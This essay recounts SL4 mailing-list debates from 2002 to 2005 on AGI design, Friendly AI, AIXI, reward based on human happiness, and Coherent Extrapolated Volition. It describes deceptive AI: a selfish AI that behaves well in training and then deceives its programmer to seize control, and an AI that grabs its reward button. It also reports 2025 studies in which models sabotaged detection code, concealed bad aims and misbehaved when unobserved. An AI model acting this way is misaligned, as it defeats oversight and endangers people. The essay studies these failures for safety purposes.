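# The SL4 mailing list, 2002 to 2005: AGI design, AI-box experiments and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

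## What was the SL4 list, and how did its members think a general intelligence could be built?

SL4 was an email list for discussing whether anyone could build machines more intelligent than people, how fast such machines would improve, and how to make them safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who was then twenty, started it in early 2000. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February, five months before the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded. The institute was a small nonprofit with Yudkowsky as its research fellow, and it later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some of the list's members went on to LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky started in 2009, and to work on AI safety.

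SL4 is short for "Shock Level 4". Yudkowsky had devised a scale of ideas about the future that ran from everyday technology at zero to the Singularity at four. By the Singularity he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. A person's level was the highest one they could contemplate calmly. In a post on "Transhumanist Moms and Dads", Yudkowsky (2000) explained that people at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He also noticed that nearly everyone had begun using the scale to describe what fascinated people instead, and supposed he would have to revise it.

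SL4 split off from the Extropians list, an older forum for people who hoped that technology would extend human life and abilities. In *my recollection of how this all got started*, one early member writes that Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many levels above what they knew, and wanted a place for those who could. The rules therefore made SL4 a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list, as Yudkowsky (2002) put it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, and favored advanced topics over "rehashing the basics". The Extropy Institute lent its server for that first online chat, and in 2004 SL4's chat page still mentioned a shared machine and a considerable overlap of people, though no formal affiliation.

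The same recollection includes Hal Finney, Eric Drexler, Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel among the big names of the time, but its author is no longer sure which of them were on which list. Goertzel certainly was on SL4. He was chief technology officer of Webmind, an AI company, and later led his own AGI project, Novamente. Lesser-known people also posted, such as Greg A (2000), a software executive who replied to a thread on the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about human extinction by promoting his firm's technology.

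### Seed AI, takeoff and Friendliness

By October 2000 Yudkowsky and Goertzel were trading comments on SL4 about how to make an AI benevolent. In a post to the Extropians list on "friendly AI" research, Yudkowsky (2000) said that Goertzel pictured an AI that grew in intelligence slowly and still lived within a human economy. Yudkowsky expected much faster growth. He hoped to persuade Goertzel, or at least get him to agree that designers should prepare for that possibility.

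The vocabulary for this disagreement comes mostly from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document that the Singularity Institute published in June 2001 with a warm endorsement from Goertzel. A *seed AI* is an AI designed to understand and improve itself, so that each improvement helps with the next. A *hard takeoff* is a rise from human-level intelligence or below to something vastly greater in "days or hours" ("weeks or hours" in one of the document's tables). A slow or *soft takeoff* takes months or years. *Friendly AI* is the study of how to make any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, however much further it advances, act in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, the other term that everyone on the list used, means a machine with general intelligence in roughly Goertzel's sense, which, unlike a chess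 program, can cope with many kinds of hard problem in many kinds of setting.

Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but his case for preparing for one did not depend on that. When planning a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that Friendly AI called for the engineer's kind of caution. An AI that stays benevolent while rapidly rewriting its own mind will presumably also stay benevolent while controlling traffic lights, but it is much less certain that an AI that is benevolent in the routine job would remain so through the rewriting.

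The analogy works as long as the extra strength is easy to add. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, saying that overdesign deserves a place "especially when it costs very little" and that some assumptions are so pessimistic that they make the problem insoluble. This left Goertzel room to disagree. If preparing for a takeoff of hours means giving up on building an AI in stages and learning from each stage, that is a large sacrifice, and the probability of such a fast takeoff does matter.

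*Creating Friendly AI* also divided the work into three problems, a division that shaped the later arguments. Content is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is getting it to learn what a correct decision would be, and structure is getting it to *want* to learn this. Yudkowsky considered only structure unique to Friendly AI, and his proposal for it concerned the supergoal, the top goal that an AI's other goals serve. An AI that is certain of its supergoal has a motive to resist anybody who tries to change it. So the designers should give it a supergoal it is unsure of, a set of probable guesses about something outside itself labelled "Friendliness". The AI would then treat what the programmers tell it, including their corrections, as useful evidence about Friendliness.

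### Five levels

All this assumed that someone could build the AI. Yudkowsky described how he thought this could be done in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a long chapter for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. He announced the draft on SL4 on 7 April 2002 and on the Extropians list (2002) two weeks later. The book did not come out until 2007.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that intelligence is useful to an organism because it can model the world, predict it and change it. In his account, a model that only matches the world is of no use. A more useful model predicts what the senses will report next, and a still more useful one lets a mind choose between futures. The most useful kind lets a mind imagine the outcome it wants and reason backward to the actions that would produce it. He then divided the machinery of intelligence into five levels, each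 built on the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

Yudkowsky observes that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell you which atoms to use or where to put them. The same applies to the *code* level of an AI. Every AI is ones and zeroes at the lowest level, but knowing this is little help in designing one.

A *sensory modality* is a module comparable to the visual cortex, with data structures that can hold a scene and processes that pick out features in it. Yudkowsky's theory also requires "feature controllers", which put features into the scene. A machine with this level can perceive a wheel, or picture one that isn't there. *Concepts* come from experience in the modalities. After enough wheels, the machine has a general notion of a wheel, which it can apply to a new image or use to alter one. A *thought* combines concepts into a structure for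 a single occasion, say two wheels in line with a rider above them. Nobody needs to have stored that combination beforehand. Yudkowsky summarized these three middle levels as "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented." *Deliberation* is a sequence of thoughts with a purpose. Given the goal of fast transport, the machine pictures the two wheels, predicts that the vehicle will fall over, tries letting the front wheel turn, and continues until it has a design.

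The first reader to reply at length was Ben Houston (2002), a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience in Ottawa, who posted "random initial comments" on the draft. Yudkowsky had taken 200 spikes a second as the characteristic top speed of neurons, and inferred that anything a brain does within a second takes fewer than 200 sequential steps. Houston had studied neurons that reach about 1,000 spikes a second. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky's view that the overall flow of human thought is serial, and considered it parallel at nearly every level, with a few bottlenecks such as speech. He pointed out that the section on thoughts described what psychologists call working memory without using the name. Houston's corrections do not refute the five levels, but they weaken the biology that Yudkowsky used to make the scheme plausible. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the draft that feature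 controllers were not part of the neuroscience of the day, and he predicted them because his theory needed them.

Yudkowsky's first reason for including so many parts was anatomical. The human cortex has 52 distinct areas on each side, and he thought of them as organs. Removing the heart does more than make a human slightly less efficient, because the heart supplies the rest of the body with oxygen.

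His second answer came from evolutionary theory. If an eye needed five genes, for retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each occurred independently in 20% of the population, the chance of an individual having all five would be 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. Complicated machinery therefore can't persist in a species as scattered variation, and practically every member must have the whole set of genes for it. So the differences that make one person a little cleverer than another are a distraction for AI designers, who need to reproduce the complexity "that separates a human from an amoeba".

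The calculation is sound, but it concerns how evolved organs come to be universal, and a mind built by engineers need not resemble an evolved one. Yudkowsky knew this, and called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". His argument depends more on his reading of AI's history as fifty years of "physics envy", the search for one simple principle from which intelligence would follow. Researchers had placed their hopes in turn in logic, parallelism and neural networks. The methods that survived were those a programmer could use without any other components in place. A richer design such as EURISKO, in which Douglas Lenat had written rules that modified other rules, got intriguing results, but almost no one reused the design.

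However, past failure is unreliable evidence. Yudkowsky conceded that "we tried it and it didn't work" would count as much against AI that cannot walk on two legs as against AI without senses. He also thought that an AI's many parts had to be the right ones, doing the right things, and that complexity for its own sake was "worse than useless".

The case for self-improvement starts from the order in which the parts of a mind are built. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once. Human ancestors therefore evolved a great deal of specialised machinery, most of it before there was any general intelligence to assist. A human designer can plan ahead and change several parts together. An AI project can therefore begin with a crude version of every part, "a complete but imbecilic mind", and use whatever intelligence that mind has to build more.

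That gives the direction of change but not its speed. An imbecilic mind may remain a poor programmer for a long time, so the case for a hard takeoff must also assume that its contributions would soon overtake those of its makers. Yudkowsky himself gave a reason to doubt this in a post to Goertzel a week after the draft. He described a small routine that tells a seed AI when a certain concept is worth trying. Because the routine runs constantly and the right conditions are rare, it is worthwhile only if the fruitless checks take less work than finding the concept some other way. He wrote that this is what self-optimisation consists of, and that "it's not as easy as it looks".

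### Generic or general

Yudkowsky posted that message, *Patterns and intelligence* (2002), on 14 April as part of an argument about evolution and neural networks. He had said that such methods were generic but not general, because they apply to any problem but solve only a small part of each. Goertzel disagreed. He thought any black-box optimisation method, meaning one that searches for good answers without using knowledge of the problem's inner structure, had "a kind of 'general intelligence'" but used too many resources.

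Yudkowsky traced the difference to two definitions of a pattern. Goertzel's, as he summarised it, begins with a measure of complexity. For a string X of ones and zeroes, let c(X) be the size of the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that produces X. Then Y is a pattern in X if

- Y is similar to X, and
- c(Y) < c(X).

A pattern is a representation of something as something simpler. Goertzel called the set of all patterns in X its structure. He also measured complexity relative to what a system already has, writing c(X|K) for the extra information that a system starting with K needs to produce X. According to Yudkowsky, Novamente's purpose was to increase the amount of pattern it contained.

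Yudkowsky changed both conditions. Write t(X) for the cost of computing X, a symbol he did not use but which makes the contrast plain. Y is now a pattern in X if

- Y is a useful approximation of X, and
- t(Y) < t(X).

A very short program can require an impossible amount of computation. For example, a program that plays perfect chess by following every possible line to the end of the game would be very short, but it would never finish working out its first move.

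Yudkowsky made the other change, from "similar" to "useful", because resemblance can mislead. Two programs that compute the Fibonacci sequence by different methods may look nothing alike in code, yet either can replace the other. If a single instruction is blanked out of one of them, the damaged copy is nearly identical to the original but may be useless. Yudkowsky saw no way to define similarity in the abstract that would sort these cases correctly, so he called an approximation useful if an AI that relies on it succeeds at whatever it is trying to predict or bring about.

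The two verdicts on neural networks follow from this difference. A neural network or an evolutionary algorithm takes little space to describe, so it looks like a strong pattern under Goertzel's definition, and it looks general because it applies to anything. Yudkowsky asked instead whether having the method greatly reduces the computation needed to solve a wide range of problems. He thought it only made them solvable in principle, given unlimited computing power, and he reserved the word "generic" for methods of that kind.

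The two men agreed on more than the labels suggest. Goertzel had said that brains get far more general intelligence than evolutionary systems do out of the same space and time. The men disagreed about whether this inefficiency is a defect in systems that already have general intelligence, or a sign that they have hardly any. If it is a defect, researchers can make a black-box method more efficient or buy more computers, but if the systems have hardly any general intelligence, the method has barely begun to solve the problem.

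Yudkowsky's main example was the match between Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue used a much simpler process, so by Goertzel's definition it held the stronger chess pattern. But the two played about equally well, even though Deep Blue searched 2 billion moves a second and Kasparov, by Yudkowsky's figure, searched 1.8. Measured by the amount of search required, Kasparov's patterns were therefore about a billion times stronger. Yudkowsky said that Deep Blue played actual chess, while Kasparov played the "Game of Regularities in Chess".

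The figure of 2 billion is wrong. IBM's published speed for the machine that won in 1997 was about 200 million positions a second. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* also gives 2 billion, so the error was not a typo. The correct speed lowers the ratio to roughly 110 million, which is still large enough for his purpose.

A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky's definition concerns the amount of computation, but he counted chess positions. His 2001 glossary puts the human brain at up to 10^17 basic operations a second. To match that, Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, would have had to use half a billion operations on each one, far more than it needed. The brain estimate is an upper bound, and only part of Kasparov's brain was playing chess, but it is still far from obvious that he used less computation than Deep Blue. The example does show that he needed to look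 at very few positions because he knew so much about chess.

### Two decades on

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that companies train on huge quantities of text and other data. Goertzel seems to have been closer to right when he argued in 2002 that black-box methods had some general intelligence and mainly lacked resources. But he did not base his own system, Novamente, on those methods. It was an engineered network of interacting nodes and links, and systems of that type have not become the strongest.

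Yudkowsky's definition of generality has held up rather well if one separates the training procedure from the network it produces. The procedure is generic in his sense, but the finished network meets his test for generality because it makes many different problems easier to solve. He had allowed for this possibility in his 2002 chapter, where he wrote that neural networks can learn any problem with a "sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". The available computing power then grew enormously. By his own account, evolution had also produced general intelligence from a generic process that required a great deal of computation.

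His advice to builders fared worse. Whatever corresponds to a visual cortex, a concept system or a faculty of deliberation in a language model developed during training, without designers building those parts and connecting them according to a plan. One could still hold that intelligence consists of many specialised parts and that trained networks contain them, but it is much harder to defend the claim that human designers would have to work out what the parts are.

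In 2002, Yudkowsky objected to black-box methods because they accomplished too little for the resources they used. In January 2026 he debated AI with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now considers Friendly AI a failed project because the field has moved to systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Others in the debate hoped that today's models would help build a "white box", a transparent AGI that reasons like a scientist, which is fairly close to what the 2002 chapter aimed for. Mindplex's reviewer, a declared supporter of AGI, doubted this because he suspected that any sufficiently complex system, including a person, is to some degree a black box.

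## Could an AI's good conduct be trained and tested, or did it need a theory first?

Yudkowsky's 2001 account of Friendly AI relied on a top goal that an AI would keep through many rewrites of its own mind. Goertzel doubted that the goal would survive them. He thought researchers would learn how to make an AI benevolent mainly by building simple AIs and watching them. Yudkowsky feared that an AI raised this way could behave well throughout its training and then kill everyone.

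### Drift

In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) shared with SL4 a rough draft from a book about his own system, Novamente. The system represented each goal as a node in its network, and no goal ranked permanently above the rest. Goertzel thought programmers could get much the same effect as a permanent top goal by constantly pumping activation into a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to form links that made its other goals subgoals of that one.

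Goertzel was less confident about what would happen next. If the system, while trying to stay Friendly, made a small mistake in rewriting itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use that poorer judgment to plan the next rewrite. He gave no figures, but if each rewrite kept 99% of the accuracy of the one before, and nothing restored the loss, about 37% would remain after a hundred rewrites.

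Goertzel thought an AI would find it very hard to keep its concept of Friendliness from changing, even if that were one of its goals. A concept in Novamente got its meaning from its links to a huge number of others, so the Friendliness node could look the same after a rewrite but mean something different. He suspected that the only protection, though not a guaranteed one, might be continual contact with people, since human minds keep their concepts aligned by dealing with one another.

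In a later message Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, whose stability nobody can work out from first principles. He expected the real study of goal systems to begin when researchers had AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied on 3 May 2002 that this was the wrong way to look at a mind, because a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, would choose its own changes. The designers would have failed, he argued, if someone looking at the finished system saw only a complex dynamic and not a mind "that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself". He also warned them not to assume that such a mind would appear by itself, because they had to know what produces it.

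That argument is a good answer to the idea that goals change at random, but a weaker one to Goertzel's example of the small mistake, because a mind that chooses carefully by a slightly wrong standard will choose a successor that is also wrong. The AI needs an outside standard to keep consulting. *Creating Friendly AI* had proposed the programmers' corrections, and the continued human contact Goertzel proposed would serve a similar purpose. Both depend on the AI remaining willing to accept correction after it has rewritten itself.

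In an essay also dated May 2002, Goertzel (2002) proposed putting different values at the top. He believed that minds naturally place abstract ideas above concrete ones. "Be good to humans" is rather concrete, so an AI that began with it as the top goal would probably demote that goal later. He preferred to start with values such as creating new patterns, keeping them diverse and preserving useful old ones. Programmers could wire these in because a program can measure them mathematically.

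Life and happiness were harder, since a young AI would have no concept of either. Teachers would have to reward Novamente when it was around living things or happy people, by raising the activity of a component called the PleasureNode. Goertzel called the chance that Friendliness would go wrong as a top goal "extremely high" and thought Yudkowsky considered it fairly low. Goertzel said nobody yet had the science to calculate it.

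Abstract values may well last longer, but they could still be unsafe for people. An AI could keep creating and preserving patterns after humanity had died out. Goertzel himself pointed out that a system with no good way of recognising happiness might become superhumanly intelligent while caring about mathematics and weather data.

He had one small practical result in favor of experimenting. In theory, an AI that valued others would not need a separate goal of self-preservation, because it would look after itself for their sake. His early prototypes needed that goal anyway, because a system has to avoid running out of memory long before it can work out why that would be bad for anyone else.

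### Silent failure

The argument continued in February 2003 on Goertzel's AGI list, which was separate from SL4. Yudkowsky asked the list to imagine a programmer who mistakenly believes that all morality is rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence can grow only linearly. The programmer therefore builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperating is in its own interest, and punishes it when it does not cooperate. Cooperating really is in the AI's interest, because it depends on the programmer for most of its information and cannot resist, so it behaves well, as the programmer's theory predicts.

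As the AI becomes more intelligent, it discovers that both beliefs are false. It could gain more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them, and its own intelligence is growing much faster than the programmer expects. It also understands deception, because the programmer had to explain it when explaining why cooperation needs safeguards. So it offers the programmer an attractive theory about a future economy shared by humans and AIs. It then asks to experiment with protein synthesis, supposedly to design a better antibiotic, and uses the access to take over.

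Yudkowsky called this a silent failure. Good behavior during training is evidence that an AI is benevolent only if a selfish AI would behave differently, and both would behave the same way. More successful lessons therefore wouldn't help the programmer tell which kind of AI they had.

Goertzel accepted that this could happen, but objected that nothing Yudkowsky had published gave even a rough, intuitive estimate of how likely it was. He thought AGI might eventually need a systematic theory of morality, but doubted that anyone knew enough to write one. He expected to learn more from experiments, and thought the mathematics would become useful as it developed alongside them. Yudkowsky answered that without a theory Goertzel could not tell whether he needed one, because the experiments might look encouraging right up to the disaster.

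On probability, Yudkowsky conceded the point about his published work. His confidence came from a theory he had not written down, which held that a moral AI must contain a specific piece of information that comes from human beings and is too long to arise by chance. He asked Goertzel to treat him as a distant expert and to judge the conclusions he couldn't explain by the quality of those he could.

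This is a lot to ask of a critic. The story of the selfish AI shows that good conduct in training can have a bad cause, but not that it usually does. It also passes quickly over a stage when the AI would be clever enough to try deception but not yet good at it. In a slow takeoff that stage might last for years, and an attentive programmer could catch a clumsy lie, but in a hard takeoff it might last only an afternoon.

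### AIXI against its copy

Yudkowsky complained that people could always escape his objections by saying that their own system would work differently. He therefore turned to AIXI, a design too exact to allow this. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist in Switzerland, defined it as an ideal agent that seeks reward in an unknown world. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the full mathematics, which had been available as a technical report since January 2003. Put simply, AIXI scores every possible policy p, meaning a complete plan of what to do after each thing it might observe, by

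V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

The sum covers every computer program q that would have produced everything AIXI has seen so far. Each program is a hypothesis about the world, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and R(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would earn in that world up to a fixed time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score.

No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. AIXI-tl is a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only decision programs that are at most l bits long, take at most t steps per turn, and come with a proof that they do not overestimate their own reward. On each turn it runs them all, which takes about t × 2^l steps, and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of posts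 from the AGI list, describes AIXI-tl as provably as intelligent as any other program of that length, apart from constant factors that may be enormous.

Yudkowsky promised a fair, physically possible task at which a human would earn more reward than AIXI-tl. Goertzel did not believe one existed. Shane Legg, another list member, guessed that it would involve Gödel's unprovable mathematical statements, but Yudkowsky thought AIXI-tl would beat people at those. His example, in a message called "Breaking AIXI-tl", was a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating. Typical payoffs are as follows, with the player's own reward first:

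| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the copy's move is already settled, defecting always scores higher: 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Two players who reason like this get 1 each. A simulated human could reason that an exact copy in an identical situation will make the same choice, so either both get 3 or both get 1, and both then cooperate.

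AIXI-tl cannot simulate its opponent, a copy of itself. Each program it considers can run for only t steps, while the copy uses about t × 2^l. Even if l is only 100 bits, that is more than 10^30 times too many. Rob B explained in *The Problem with AIXI*, a later dialogue on LessWrong, that AIXI-tl has no reason to think it resembles the other agents it observes. It models a world that sends it observations and receives its actions, but it does not include itself in that world.

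AIXI-tl might still cooperate for the wrong reason. The rule "the other player's move is always the same as mine" is a very short program, and repeated rounds against an exact copy with identical inputs would never contradict it. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his message. He expected more complicated problems of cooperation to defeat AIXI-tl, but said he had not proved it. In the contest, the human plays a human and AIXI-tl plays AIXI-tl, so they face different opponents. Hutter's optimality result compares agents in the same environment, so the example does not refute it.

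The example does show that Hutter's mathematics leaves out a situation that real machines can face. Discussion of a related case under another LessWrong post, *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, reached a similarly modest conclusion. One critic argued that AIXI's learning rule could discover the relevant facts, and the reply made only the weaker claim that AGI takes more than approximating AIXI ever more closely. Yudkowsky later helped to work out a formal alternative. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will.

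None of this is much evidence about Novamente, which was a different design. Yudkowsky wanted Goertzel to treat AIXI as a practice exercise and, if he couldn't see how his training methods would fail on it, to admit that he wasn't ready to build a superhuman AI. Goertzel, who was about to leave for a funding meeting, replied that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments didn't indicate what his team would notice about a system they knew far better.

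A simpler problem with AIXI is more relevant to Novamente. Rob B points out that if people reward AIXI by pressing a button, it will eventually learn that the best policy is to seize the button and stop anyone from interfering. Until then, it earns reward by pleasing them. In his essay, Goertzel gave Novamente the basic goal of satisfying its PleasureNode, which its teachers could stimulate. He needed some reason to expect that a much more intelligent Novamente would keep valuing happy people and not just stimulate its own PleasureNode.

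### Training an AI on human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was willing to base an AI's morality entirely on reward. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted to SL4 and the AGI list on 9 May, Hibbard (2003) complained that the Singularity Institute had left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined. He argued that the Institute's AI could not work out what Friendliness meant until it was superintelligent, so someone would have to choose the values that guided its learning before then. He expected a corporation seeking profit or a government seeking power to choose them. He wanted a public movement to force governments to regulate AI.

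Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who understood minds well enough to give an AI chosen values could give it values representative of humanity. People who lacked that understanding and fought over whose values to install were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He agreed that his own theory was incomplete, and he had little evidence for his hope that nobody capable of building a Friendly AI would put it to selfish use.

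Hibbard proposed instead to give the AI simple measures of human happiness as its first values. People would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would become the AI's reward. He compared this to a baby, who at first values its mother's warmth, milk and smiles and gradually learns to love her as a person. Like Goertzel, he wanted to keep people involved to guard against drift, and he argued that an AI rewarded by human happiness would have no motive to design a successor that left them out.

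Hibbard thought there would be time for politics because the first intelligent machines might be decades away. The Singularity would come years or decades after that, since machines would need long experience to make good judgments. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable regulation, and Hibbard drafted one on 29 May. It required any machine that could learn and that performed more than about 10^15 operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial value. The government would either run the sole project itself or license others and place inspectors in their teams. Chips would stop working in large, uncertified clusters.

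The threshold is now outdated, since a single AI chip of the early 2020s can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. But Hibbard was right that powerful AI would come from rich organisations with enormous computing facilities, so inspectors would know where to look.

Yudkowsky's main objection was to the reward itself. In a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply of 30 May, Yudkowsky said that an AI could satisfy it with a euphoria drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that looked and sounded happy. He argued that the system would seem to work as long as the AI could not replace people with mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent AI would understand that lasting happiness comes from family, freedom and meaningful work. He said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll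 and a tape recording.

Hibbard's answer explains how the AI would learn what makes people happy, but not why an AI rewarded by a program that recognises happy faces would want people to be happy. Hibbard presumably wanted both to hear his wife's voice and for her to be happy. Evolution and a shared life had given him each wish.

The better-known version of the objection comes from a book chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006, in which he asks whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard protested on SL4 that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not be making a mistake by its own standard. Nobody would have trained it to reject molecular smiley faces early on, because it could not yet make them. Once it could, the frowns of a few programmers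 would count for very little against so many smiles.

In his published response, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning in general with one kind of neural network. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* records that Hibbard also saw a contradiction in an AI being clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a person from a picture. But there is no contradiction if the AI can tell them apart and its reward does not depend on the difference.

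By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper he warned that a fixed recogniser would be unsafe in a changing world, and suggested one that kept learning, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the original. That seems too harsh, since people could now correct the recogniser when something new appeared. But the recogniser also determines who counts as a person, so if it ever classified the mannequins as people, their agreement would count too. In later work Hibbard gave up rewards based directly on what an AI observes, and argued for goals defined over its model of the world, with human values learned statistically.

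### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can now look for silent failure in real systems. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, about half of its answers were reassuring replies that hid bad aims found in its private reasoning.

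The team then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation. It behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. This is close to what Yudkowsky described and awkward for Hibbard, because rewarding the appearance of good conduct had produced good conduct mainly in the kinds of situation the trainers checked. But the researchers found the problem in a model too weak to do much harm, and they found a remedy by experiment, which is how Goertzel had hoped to learn. When they told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared.

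Such experiments become harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, described an example in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written rules against deception before acting. In a wide range of situations outside its training, the rate at which it secretly broke or evaded instructions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more when the researchers altered its reasoning to remove that awareness.

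## What did Yudkowsky propose in 2004 that a Friendly AI should do?

In May 2004, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what people would decide if they were wiser and better informed, and act on whatever they would then agree about. Hibbard wanted an AI to value human happiness, and Goertzel wanted it to value new patterns, but Yudkowsky had no comparable answer until then. He had described how an AI could hold an uncertain goal called Friendliness and learn about it from its programmers, but not what the programmers should try to teach it.

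Yudkowsky first called the idea Collective Volition and posted an essay about it on SL4's wiki. In a notice carried by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire species was okay with it. He received several objections. He also warned that deciding what a Friendly AI should do was easier than giving an AI any goal at all that would not accidentally wipe out humanity, a technical problem the essay left aside.

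### Fred's diamond

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has to choose between box A and box B, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses A and asks for it. A friend who knows the diamond is in B would not help Fred by giving him A. Yudkowsky called A Fred's *decision* and B his *volition*, because Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

The next question for Fred is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so he would need years of education before he could answer, and that education might turn him into any of several different people. But he already has wishes that bear on the question. For example, he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

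Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far an AI could trust such a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. He would readily agree with it at a short distance, need a long education before it seemed obvious at a medium distance, and find it incomprehensible at a long distance.

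Yudkowsky thought only short distances were acceptable between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He exempted superintelligent AI from this rule. He thought a genie that explained why Fred's wish was deadly, then granted it because Fred insisted, would be hardly better than a murderer. The exemption makes sense only if the AI predicts people much better than their friends can, and its designers would have to establish that before relying on it.

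### The formula

Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, in what he called poetic terms. CEV is what we would wish if we "knew more", as in the diamond example, and "thought faster", which he extended to include thinking better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

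The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's actual motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his wish to become less hateful would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve was not part of Fred's volition, at a medium distance. The fourth condition is that we "had grown up farther together". A person who reasoned alone in a padded cell would miss what people learn about kindness from one another.

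The next two clauses deal with disagreement. The AI should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", and leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices nobody has made yet. It should also act where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". In a later clarification quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said the name means that the AI should act on the coherent parts of people's volitions, without assuming that the volitions are coherent overall.

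The formula also applies to itself. Volition is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so the AI first determines whether Fred would want his hatred to count, and then what he wants. The clause "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the whole process to rewrite or replace itself.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He gave no formula, but as an illustration, if each muddled preference counts for 0.1 and each clear one for 1, then out of every hundred people the sixty contribute 6 and the ten contribute 10. Any such sum requires a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, and he did not say how to construct one.

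Yudkowsky also proposed requiring less agreement to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this would probably justify preventing people from destroying the cheesecakes they had, but would not justify filling their lives with cheesecake. The more of the future a decision closes off, the more agreement it needs, so steering humanity toward one narrow outcome requires much more than forbidding one narrow thing.

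### Off switches

If spread and muddle make the answer too chaotic, a young Friendly AI must not guess. It should set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity proved incoherent, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to extrapolate it to "fail visibly and safely".

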